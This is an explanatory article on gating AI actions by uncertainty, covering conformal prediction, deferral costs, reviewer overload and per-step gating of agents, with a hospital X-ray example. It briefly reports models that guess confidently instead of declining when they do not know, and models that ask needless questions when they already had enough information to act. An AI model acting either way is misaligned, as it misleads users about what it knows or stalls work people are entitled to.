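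Another of their experiments shows that different methods detect different kinds of unfamiliarity. The researchers trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could identify red ones. Most red wines lie far from the white ones, and the SNGP model scored 0.976 and an ensemble 0.968. The researchers then limited the comparison to red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, so that the reds differed mainly in how their measurements combined. The SNGP score fell to 0.547, close to chance, and the ensemble's to 0.666. A classifier trained to separate the same wines scored 0.954, so the measurements contained enough information to tell them apart. In a hospital, a distance method such as SNGP might flag a film with unusual contrast but miss one that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

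Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports that the rank correlation between the two estimates reached 0.91 for one model. A gate that used those estimates to choose between two fallbacks would gain little information from the second estimate. Some correlation is real, however, because places with few data can also be noisy. Wizgall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and one common definition of epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was 0.36 for their ordinary ensemble, slightly below the true value, but 0.57 for an evidential network and 1.00 for a method based on decision trees.

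Evidential networks did poorly in both benchmarks, possibly for several reasons. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a model trained on four images of handwritten digits. The model assigned zero evidence to two of them and stopped learning from them, because the training signal vanishes at zero evidence. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) found that an evidential model's epistemic uncertainty sometimes rose as the training set grew, although more data should reduce it. Newer versions are designed to correct these faults, but a hospital should test vacuity before accepting it as a measure of missing knowledge.

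### When the models agree and are wrong

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would miss some unfamiliar cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty is about which label is correct, not about whether the input belongs to the kind of data the model was built for. With enough training data, this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but the model can still receive unfamiliar inputs. If someone uploads an X-ray of a hand, all four models might return 0.99 for "normal" because they find no sign of lung disease.

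Models in an ensemble also share their training data, labels and usually their design, so they can share mistakes. If the radiologists who labelled the training films often missed small collapsed lungs, every model will learn to miss them. Wizgall and colleagues split the true epistemic uncertainty into the spread of the explanations that still fit the data and how far the model's prediction is from their average. Every method they tested tracked the spread better than the sum of the two, so a model can be wrong and still have a low uncertainty estimate. The debating language models in *From Debate to Decision* also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

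Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they differ in ways that affect the likely error. The hospital group could train one model on labels from CT scans and another on labels from radiology reports. If the reports missed the small collapsed lungs but the CT scans did not, the two models could disagree about them.

### Confidence signals from language models

A language model can write its answer in many ways, so a probability for each label is often unavailable. Instead, the system can use stated confidence, where it prompts the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. It can also ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 bits if all have the same meaning and 0.72 bits if eight have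 one meaning and two have another.

These signals measure different things. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) compared four older models' assessments of their own answers with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty calculated from inside the model. As expected, higher uncertainty was associated with lower stated confidence, but the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.27 in magnitude. The two measures were useful on different sets of questions, so neither can replace the other.

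Agreement among sampled answers has a more serious weakness. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows that when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer look more certain. Repeated sampling reduces random variation but doesn't correct the model's bias. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer has about a 75% chance of winning a majority vote among 11 samples and about a 98% chance among 101 samples.

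Mouzouni proposes checking the most frequent answers against labelled questions. The share that is acceptable, with a small correction for the number of questions, gives a "reliability level" for that model and task. This level ranged from 66.5% to 96.8% for five older models. It can help a hospital decide whether to use a model for a task, but it is the same for every question in that task. Asking a second language model to check the answers was a poor substitute for labelled questions, since the second model approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers.

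In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe confidence signals that match average accuracy across many questions but cannot separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Such a signal might help a gate decide which questions to pass to a person, but it would be poor at choosing among several draft answers. A signal for single answers is also of little use for judging a whole agent run, in which small errors can build up from step to step.

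Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test because grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

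Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first also answers 59% of the other 30 incorrectly and declines the rest, so about 18 of its answers are wrong, an error rate of 20% among the answers it gives. The second incorrectly answers only 4% of the other 30, which is about one wrong answer and an error rate of 1.7%. If a gate lets the system continue whenever the model answers, replacing the second model with the first would multiply the system's error rate by about twelve without any change to the gate.

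A low guessing rate does not mean that a model knows much. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The rate may also depend on the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon is listed at 4% with medium effort, below its October figure for high effort. The hospital should therefore measure the guessing rate for the exact configuration it plans to use, with questions from its own work.

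### When a stricter threshold helps

Whichever signal the hospital chooses, the gate will compare it with a threshold, and a stricter threshold can sometimes raise the error rate among admitted cases. Doku's confidence gate theorem gives the exact condition under which this cannot happen. Raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases whose confidence c lies between them. The accuracy of the admitted cases never falls if and only if, for every such a and b, the removed cases are on average no more accurate than the cases that stay:

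E[accuracy | a ≤ c < b] ≤ E[accuracy | c ≥ b].

Doku calls a range that breaks this rule an inversion zone. Suppose 200 films have a probability for "normal" between 0.95 and 0.99, and 199 of them are normal. Another 300 films have a probability of at least 0.99, but only 294 are normal because this group includes misread films from the new machine. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 then lowers the share of filed reports that are correct from 98.6% to 98.0%.

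Doku presents the theorem mainly as the basis for a practical check, in which users group labelled cases by confidence and look for inversions before using the gate. There were no inversions in a test on 10,000 hospital stays, in which the system assigned each patient to a care pathway. Accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest, though the highest band contained only 233 stays.

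Doku also tested which signals meet the condition, using a system that predicts how people will rate movies. The simplest signal was the number of earlier ratings on record for the viewer or the movie. The system dropped its least confident predictions in five steps, up to 25% of the total, and Doku counted the steps on which the average error rose:

| Test | Confidence signal | Steps on which error rose |
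|---|---|---|
| New viewers | Record count | 0 |
| New movies | Record count | 1 |
| Later ratings | Record count | 3 |
| Later ratings | None (random choice) | 3 |
| Later ratings | How recent the records are | 2 |
| Later ratings | Disagreement among five models | 1 |

Record counts worked for new viewers and movies because the errors there came from sparse data, which a count measures directly. The one violation for new movies was a negligible rise of 0.0001. In the tests on later ratings, the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, after people's tastes had changed. Predictions for a viewer with hundreds of old ratings still received high confidence, even if those ratings no longer reflected the viewer's tastes. The error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 as the system dropped the 10% of predictions with the fewest records, and then rose to 1.035.

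When Doku recalibrated the threshold on recent ratings, violations over four periods rose from 11 to 14. A new threshold changes how many cases the gate admits but not their order, which was wrong. Adding record counts to the recency information also made things worse, because the counts dominated the combined signal.

These counts are a crude measure because they give a rise of 0.0001 the same weight as one of 0.007, and the result for changing tastes comes from a single dataset. Still, the same mechanism could operate in a hospital. Counting the training films from each machine would identify a new machine, but it would not detect that a software update had changed the contrast of images from an old machine with 50,000 films on record.

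### Screening cases before building the set

TRUECAM, a system for lung cancer diagnosis, combines the detection of unfamiliar cases with conformal prediction. The version described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, is a preprint, and the figures below come from it; *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in June 2026. The system examines digital slides of lung tissue and distinguishes two types of cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. It works in three steps:

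1. An SNGP network processes the many small tiles that make up a slide, and the system rejects the slide if it looks unfamiliar.
2. The system discards ambiguous tiles, such as those that show only normal tissue. This removed two thirds of the training tiles.
3. Conformal prediction produces a set with one or both cancer types. A set with both counts as an abstention.

With a 95% coverage target and only lung slides, the system abstained on about 15 patients and reduced wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4.

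To test the first step, the researchers added slides from 631 patients with other cancers. TRUECAM rated such a slide as less familiar than a lung slide with probability 0.949, compared with 0.884 for dropout sampling and 0.876 for an ordinary network. The best detector used the ordinary class probabilities rather than the network's separate uncertainty output. SNGP training and the removal of ambiguous tiles had improved those probabilities.

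Without this screening, an equal mix of lung and other slides reduced coverage from the intended 95% to 47.8%. Half the slides showed neither type of lung cancer, so no prediction set could contain their true label, whatever the choice of alpha. Covering 95% of the other half gives 47.5% overall. Removing nearly all of the unfamiliar slides brought coverage back close to its target.

However, a detector that caught 99% of the unfamiliar slides also rejected 39% of the valid ones. If the hospital group's detector had the same error rates and 20 of its 1,000 daily films were unfamiliar, it would flag about 402 films, 382 of them false alarms. TRUECAM therefore uses a less strict detector and adds a form of conformal risk control, which enlarges the prediction sets to allow for unfamiliar slides the detector misses. This kept coverage close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures of valid and unfamiliar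 slides, but it led to more abstentions.

The test is also easier than many real situations. A laboratory's records normally show which organ a slide came from, so checking them could catch most of these cases without an uncertainty estimate. A lung slide prepared with an unusual stain would be a harder and more relevant test. Hong Kong Polytechnic University (2026) reports that the method also works for breast, brain and kidney cancers and for a task with 46 classes.

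An earlier study of prostate tissue shows that much of the safety in such systems can come from abstaining. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, an AI system made 44 errors on atypical tissue. Conformal prediction reduced these to 3, but it also flagged 143 cases, or 80%, as unreliable. The 3 remaining errors were roughly 8% of the about 36 cases it did not flag, which would be far too high an error rate for a gate that acts without a human.

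### Veto, router or log entry

A gate can use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to block an action, to choose where a case goes next, or only to keep a record.

A veto makes the estimate a hard condition, so a film that looks too unfamiliar goes to a radiologist however confident the model is. This is appropriate when the estimate reliably detects a known type of unfamiliar film and the hospital can handle the false alarms. A film that passes must still meet the gate's other conditions. If a record, such as a machine's serial number, can show whether a film is unfamiliar, the gate should check it first and use the estimate to detect unfamiliar films that the records miss.

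A hospital can use the estimate as a router, to choose between fallbacks for films that the gate has already held back. It might send a film to a chest specialist if the models disagree strongly, and for a routine reading if the models agree that the film is ambiguous. Some of the language-model agents in the survey by Zhang and colleagues similarly use uncertainty to decide when to call an outside tool. The estimate doesn't need to be as reliable for routing as for a veto, because a radiologist sees the film in either case. But routing only makes sense if the two kinds of uncertainty differ on the hospital's own films. If their correlation is 0.91, as in the wildfire model, the hospital may as well use one number and one worklist.

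The hospital should log the estimate without using it in the gate until it has shown that the estimate catches errors the existing gate misses. It can test this by comparing the gate with and without the estimate at the same admission rate, using labelled films that include unfamiliar ones. A language model's stated confidence and an evidential network's vacuity should likewise only be logged at first. The hospital can use the log to spot a machine whose films suddenly receive high uncertainty estimates, but it should not assume that the most uncertain films are the best ones to label for further training. On the two collections of tabular data that Hofman and colleagues tested, most methods chose examples to label no better than random selection did.

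## Choosing what happens when the gate does not admit an action

The gate will hold back some films whichever signals it uses. A radiologist then has to read each of those films while the patient waits, and the radiologist can also be wrong. Designers need to weigh these drawbacks against the risk of letting the system act, and choose a fallback that can actually help.

### The cost of deferring

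Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper on rejection, compares two expected costs. If p is the probability that the proposed action is wrong, acting costs p times the cost of an error on average. The gate should act when this is less than the cost of passing the case to someone else:

p < cost of deferring / cost of an error.

Suppose a hospital group rates the harm of a wrongly filed report at 500 and the staff time for a radiologist's reading at 5, on a common scale. The gate should then file a report only if the probability that the report is wrong is below 5/500, or 1%. This limit applies to each film, so the error rate among filed reports will be below 1%. If the hospital group has also set a maximum error rate of 0.1% for filed reports, the gate has to meet both requirements.

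The calculation so far assumes that the radiologist is always right. If the radiologist errs on 0.8% of such films, and these errors also cost 500, deferring costs 5 + 0.008 × 500 = 9. The limit rises to 9/500, or 1.8%. With q as the reviewer's probability of error on the film, the rule becomes

p − q < cost of a reading / cost of an error.

The value of a review therefore depends on how much more often the model errs than the reviewer would on the same film. The hospital can't use the radiologists' overall error rate for q, because the films the gate holds back are probably harder than average.

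*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested deferral on 15 public datasets in which the important cases, such as card fraud and truck failures, are the minority. The system used the single-member rule and deferred all other cases. With costs of 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, its average cost per case was 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a rule that never deferred and always chose the lower-cost label. The system reduced costs only when the reviewers' error rate was below 18%.

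They also calculate a break-even cost of review, which is the reduction in error costs per case divided by the share of cases deferred. If a gate saves the hospital an average of 3 per film in errors and defers 60% of films, it pays for itself as long as a reading costs less than 3/0.6, or 5. Because this is an average, a gate that pays for itself overall may still defer many films for which a reading costs more than the harm it prevents.

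Delay adds to the loss from deferring. If waiting causes an average harm of 3 per film, the total loss from deferring a film is 12 and the limit rises to 2.4%. But most of this harm falls on the few patients with urgent findings. The hospital can reduce it by having radiologists read the most suspicious films first, which is safer than filing more reports unread.

Sometimes stopping is itself dangerous. The F-16 with an unconscious pilot would have been destroyed without a manoeuvre. If a self-driving car's estimate is too uncertain for it to cross a junction, it can wait, but it may then block an ambulance. Suppose the harm from a wrong crossing is scored at 10,000, and the harm from waiting in the road at 1 on a quiet street and 20 when emergency vehicles need to pass. The car should cross if the risk is below 0.01% in the first case and below 0.2% in the second. If it can instead pull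 over, with a harm of 3, the second limit falls to 0.03%. A better fallback therefore allows a stricter limit, even if the uncertainty estimate stays the same.

### Equal risk, different prospects of rescue

Suppose the label "normal" has a 5% probability of being wrong on each of two films. On the first, the possible error is missing a small collapsed lung, which a specialist would notice. On the second, it is missing a tumour hidden behind the heart, which only a CT scan would show. Although the two labels are equally likely to be wrong, sending both films to a specialist helps only the first patient.

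Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied this problem in language-model agents. They define the intervention advantage as

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h),

where h is the agent's run so far and Q is the expected utility of each choice from that point, including its costs. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and that handing the task to a stronger model costs 0.05. Two runs each have an 82% risk of failure if the agent continues. The stronger model would succeed 90% of the time in run A and 10% of the time in run B.

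| Choice | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Hand off | 0.75 | −0.85 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The intervention advantage is 1.39 in run A and −0.21 in run B. The best choice is to hand off run A and quit run B, but a gate that receives only the 82% has to treat both runs the same way.

Ordinary logs record what happened after an agent's action, but not what a handoff would have achieved instead. The researchers therefore used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks where they could replay runs exactly. They returned the agent to a chosen step and checked that the replay matched the original. They then tried all three options from that step: continuing, handing off to an idealised expert, and quitting. They used the outcomes to train controllers to choose between these options. In use, a controller receives only the run so far.

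The researchers measured regret, the average gap between the utility of the best option and that of the option chosen. In the main comparison, they kept the input features, the type of model and the method of setting thresholds the same, and changed only what the model learned to predict:

| Training target | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
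| Intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of the handoff | 0.094 |

Basing decisions on the utility of the handoff instead of on failure removed about four fifths of the regret. Using the intervention advantage, which is the utility of a handoff minus the utility of continuing, did slightly worse, probably because this difference isn't enough to determine when to quit. For example, if continuing is worth −0.9 and a handoff −0.5, the advantage is 0.4, but quitting is better than either. A controller that used both utilities, with a decision rule adapted to two numbers, had the lowest regret, at 0.069.

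Better calibration did not solve the problem. Among the steps with a failure score above 0.7, the best choice was to hand off in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%, and the two kinds of step were mixed throughout that range. Recalibration changes the scores but normally keeps their order, so it can't separate these cases. Recalibrating one confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after the researchers chose new thresholds.

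Chow's rule still needs calibrated probabilities because its threshold is calculated from the losses assigned to errors and rejections. Zhang and colleagues instead chose their thresholds by looking at outcomes.

The researchers then tested the controllers on 300 unseen tasks, with GPT-5.4 in place of the idealised expert. A controller that acted on the risk of failure handed off 48% of the tasks and succeeded on 37%. One trained on the outcomes of interventions handed off 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing off every task gave a success rate of only 40%. The second controller's average utility was just 0.030 above that of quitting every task immediately, because a failure lowered utility as much as a success raised it. The test does not show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to quit.

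The results were weaker elsewhere:

| Benchmark | Regret, acting on failure risk | Regret, trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The difference on HotpotQA was too small to distinguish from chance. On both reasoning benchmarks, the intervention had the same model check its answer and try again, which may have been too weak to be worth targeting. To test this, the researchers replaced it with an intervention that supplied the correct answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, but the gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. This suggests that the failure score already contained most of the information needed on HotpotQA.

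A hospital can't replay a patient's treatment, but it can collect similar evidence by having specialists read a random sample of films, including some that the gate would file, and comparing their readings with later CT scans. This would show on which kinds of film specialists correct the model's errors and on which they make the same mistakes.

### Interventions that cause failures

An intervention can also spoil a case that would have gone well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a small language model, called a critic, that predicted whether an agent's run would fail. In tests, the critic gave a failing run a higher risk than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

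Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). If intervention rescues 20% of failures and spoils 20% of successes, it helps only when the agent fails more than half the time.

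The researchers tried four versions of the intervention on each agent. Even the best one rarely helped:

| Agent | HotpotQA alone | HotpotQA, best version | ALFWorld alone | ALFWorld, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On HotpotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. Undoing an action often made the agent abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search.

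Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of about 50 tasks before using an intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen-3-8B failed on about 89% of tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%. For the intervention to help, the failure rate had to exceed 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the formula correctly predicted an improvement. But the estimate of d is fragile, because with 50 tasks, an 89% failure rate leaves only five or six successes from which to estimate it. Vasudev and colleagues did not test whether a pilot on one kind of task predicts results on another.

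One study concludes that undoing an action and retrying would have raised success on HotpotQA by only 4 to 8 percentage points, even with perfect failure prediction. This limit does not apply to every intervention. In the ALFWorld replays of Zhang and colleagues, an expert could rescue many runs that were likely to fail, so choosing the right runs for the expert to take over made a large difference. A hospital should therefore measure r and d for the fallback it will use.

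For a radiologist's reading, d is the share of correct "normal" results that the radiologist changes to a false finding. The formula treats all errors alike, so the hospital has to add the cost of each kind. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of films, and the radiologist corrects 90% of these errors but adds a false finding to 2% of the correct results. The reading lowers overall accuracy because it corrects the results for 0.9% of films and makes about 2% wrong. But if a missed finding costs 500 and a false one costs 20, each reading prevents 4.5 of harm on average and causes 0.4. The net benefit of 4.1 is below the reading's cost of 5, so Chow's rule would leave these films with the system.

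### When more information is worth its cost

The gate can trigger a request for more information instead of escalating a film. In decision theory, the value of information is the difference between the best expected result with the information and the best without it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* uses this measure to compare ways of presenting uncertainty, and a gate can use it to determine whether to trigger a request.

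Suppose a side view of the chest always shows whether a finding is urgent, but can't separate a normal film from one with a minor finding. With the hospital's utility table and calibrated probabilities, the side view is worth the following:

| Normal, minor, urgent | Best result without it | Best result with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 8.66 (file) | 9.75 | 1.09 |
| 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 5.58 (routine reading) | 8.74 | 3.16 |
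| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 4.80 (urgent reading) | 7.95 | 3.15 |

For the second film, the side view leads to an urgent reading 6% of the time, with a utility of 9, which contributes 0.06 × 9, or 0.54, to the average. Otherwise the system files the report, which contributes 0.74 × 10 + 0.20 × 4, or 8.2. The average utility is 8.74.

If the staff time and radiation for the extra image count as a loss of 2, the gate should request it for the last two films. The side view is worth no more for the third film than for the second, even though the third is far more uncertain. It might even be a poor choice for the third, since that patient has a 25% chance of an urgent finding and would have to wait for the image. When a side view arrives, the gate has to repeat its other checks, because the request may have changed in the meantime.

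Information is useful to a decision only if it could change the action. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give the example of a group choosing an apartment when one of its preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, an agent doesn't need to ask about it. The agent should ask only when there is an acceptable choice for each possible preference but no choice is acceptable for all of them. If no apartment meets the budget, asking about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose changing a requirement.

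Recent models often ask questions when they should act. Li and colleagues gave four models 4,320 tasks whose correct decisions they had computed exactly. GPT-6-Astra decided correctly on 92.57% of them, and 303 of its 321 failures were on tasks where it already had enough information to act, as were 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 failures. Part of the problem was the wording of the prompt. In another test, the researchers paired similar tasks, only one of which required an intervention. GPT-6-Astra got both right in 76.67% of pairs, and in 98.33% when the prompt specified what an answer had to contain.

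A gate has to estimate the value of an answer before it receives one. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a controller that does this for an agent learning to navigate a simple simulated world. The controller predicts the possible replies from a language model and estimates how much each would improve the agent's next decision. It then subtracts a margin for error and queries the model only if the result is at least as large as the cost of the query.

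On one task, the controller slightly improved the agent's score with 75 to 82 requests for advice. An agent that asked at every step made about 3,400 requests and did worse than one that never asked, because bad advice replaced good decisions. On a second task, the controller made no measurable difference. It also did no better than a simple schedule that made the same number of requests early in each episode. The version with a formal guarantee needed such a large margin that it never asked at all. The experiment supports asking rarely, but it doesn't show that the controller picked the right moments.

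### What reviewers do with a prediction set

When the gate escalates a film, it can show the radiologist the conformal prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that a set does not rank its members, so even a perfectly rational radiologist who wants the best average result has no single correct way to use it. The max-min rule suits only a radiologist who wants to guard against the worst case.

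People use the sets in different ways. In an image-labelling experiment from 2024, some participants chose a label and then checked whether the set contained it, while others looked at the set first and considered only the labels in it. Lu and colleagues interviewed clinicians in 2022. Some wanted to use the sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and others wanted to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

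Readers can easily misinterpret a set by treating its members as equally likely and everything else as impossible. For the film with probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, they would then take the set {normal, minor} to mean a 50% chance of each and no chance of an urgent finding. Another common mistake is to apply the coverage, which is an average, to an individual case.

Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found in 2023 that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set. This restriction prevents some mistakes, but it guarantees an error whenever the set omits the true label. If 5% of the sets for 400 escalated films omit the true label, a radiologist restricted to the sets will get at least 20 films wrong. The restriction also stops the radiologist from using information that the model lacks. For example, a patient who has suddenly become breathless may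 need urgent attention even if "urgent" isn't in the set.

Radiologists who are free to disagree with the model may still rely on it too much. If they accept half of its errors, a reading prevents only half the expected harm. With costs of 500 for a model error and 5 for a reading, deferring is then worthwhile only when the risk of error is above 2% instead of 1%, even if the radiologists make no mistakes of their own. Deferring is never worthwhile if they always accept the model's answer.

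The hospital can measure this by having radiologists record a reading before they see the set and then letting them revise it. The revisions show how often radiologists correct a mistake after seeing the set and how often they introduce one. These rates are the set's r and d. Recording two readings takes extra time, so the hospital might do it for only a sample of films.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

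Suppose the gate escalates 120 films a day to a team of specialists who can review 100. The queue grows by 20 films a day, so after 30 days 600 films are waiting, which is six days' work. Then a new X-ray machine produces images that the gate flags as unfamiliar, and escalations rise to 300 a day. The queue now grows by 200 films a day and gains another 1,000 in five days.

According to Singh and colleagues, the queue is stable only if the number of cases deferred each day is less than the number the reviewers can handle. If 1,000 films arrive each day and 12% are deferred, reviewers who can handle 100 a day receive 120, and the queue grows without limit. Operating just below capacity is also risky because arrivals vary. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, an average of about 8 cases wait when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and about 98 when the reviewer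 is busy 99% of the time. Heavy workloads can also tire reviewers and raise their error rate.

Singh and colleagues propose, as one remedy, raising alpha when the queue is full, which makes the prediction sets smaller and sends fewer cases to reviewers. This keeps the queue stable, but it relaxes the gate just when many cases may be unfamiliar. Adding the growing delay to the penalty for deferring in Chow's rule has the same effect, because the rule then accepts more unread reports. For films from an unfamiliar machine, the hospital would do better to bring in more radiologists or stop using the machine until it has recalibrated the system.

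A similar overload occurred with self-driving taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests", and the backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion.

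In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars wait until a remote worker answers, which normally happens quickly. It reported no notable problems in the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

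Stopping a car was not a safe fallback for the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked its way, and a fire crew that encountered another on the way to a fire. The records don't show whether these cars were waiting for confirmation. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

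According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". Each request may have been reasonable on its own, but one power cut made many cars uncertain at once, and they all relied on the same remote workers. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline.

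Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as without power, which tells every car there about the outage and reduces requests. The hospital could add a similar alert for sudden increases in escalations from one X-ray machine, so that an engineer can investigate the machine instead of leaving specialists to discover the same problem film by film. The hospital also needs a second fallback for cases that wait too long. For example, if no specialist has read an escalated film within four hours, the system could send it to the radiologist on duty and alert the doctor who ordered it.

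## Gating each step of a longer task

So far the gate has decided on one action per film. Suppose the hospital group builds an agent that handles the whole request. It finds the patient's record, fetches earlier films, compares them, drafts the report, files it, writes to the doctor and cancels any follow-up scan that the result makes unnecessary. This takes twenty steps, and a gate checks each one.

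If each step of a 20-step task is right 99% of the time, the share of runs without an error depends on how errors are distributed across runs. If errors are independent, 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, of runs contain no error. If they always occur in the same runs, 99% contain none. If no run contains more than one error, 20% of runs contain an error and 80% contain none. This is the worst case, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the steps' error rates.

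The hospital can use that sum to set an error limit for each step. To guarantee that at least 95% of runs contain no error, even if errors in different steps are related, it can divide the permitted 5% equally among the twenty steps, allowing each an error rate of 0.25%. Assuming independence would raise this limit only to 0.256%.

A stricter error limit for each step reduces the share of steps the gate admits. Suppose the gate admits 95% of steps at an error rate of 1% but only 80% at 0.25%. For a 20-step request, the average number of steps it holds back rises from one to four. At 1,000 requests a day, staff would have to answer 4,000 questions daily. If the gate's decisions are independent, the share of requests that finish without interruption falls from 36% to 1%.

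Staff errors on escalated steps also count toward the error budget. If staff err on 0.8% of the steps they receive, the combined error rate is 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 0.8%, or 0.36% per step, which exceeds the limit even though the gate met its target.

Certifying the budget also takes a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that one kind of step has an error rate of at most 0.25% takes 1,197 admitted cases without an error, and the agent may have twenty kinds of step. By contrast, 59 independent complete runs without a failure show with the same confidence that at least 95% of tasks succeed. This test automatically accounts for dependence between steps, but it can't be used to decide which step of a particular run to stop.

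### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated tasks

An agent's confidence is calibrated for steps if steps given 90% confidence succeed 90% of the time. It is calibrated for tasks if, at any given step, runs given a 90% chance of final success go on to succeed 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin example to show that calibration for steps does not guarantee calibration for tasks.

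In their example, an agent takes two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, and so does the task. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each succeeds half the time, but the task always fails. A confidence of 50% per step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, which is too low for the first case and too high for the second.

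For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With more than two steps, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the probability that every step succeeds. That probability is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, where a planner calculates the remaining distance to the goal to show whether each step was a mistake. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no mistake in those steps, because the errors clustered in the same runs. However, in a separate test with chains of four questions, overconfidence at individual steps distorted the product about ten times as much as dependence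 did. A hospital that multiplies an agent's stated confidences should therefore check them for overconfidence first.

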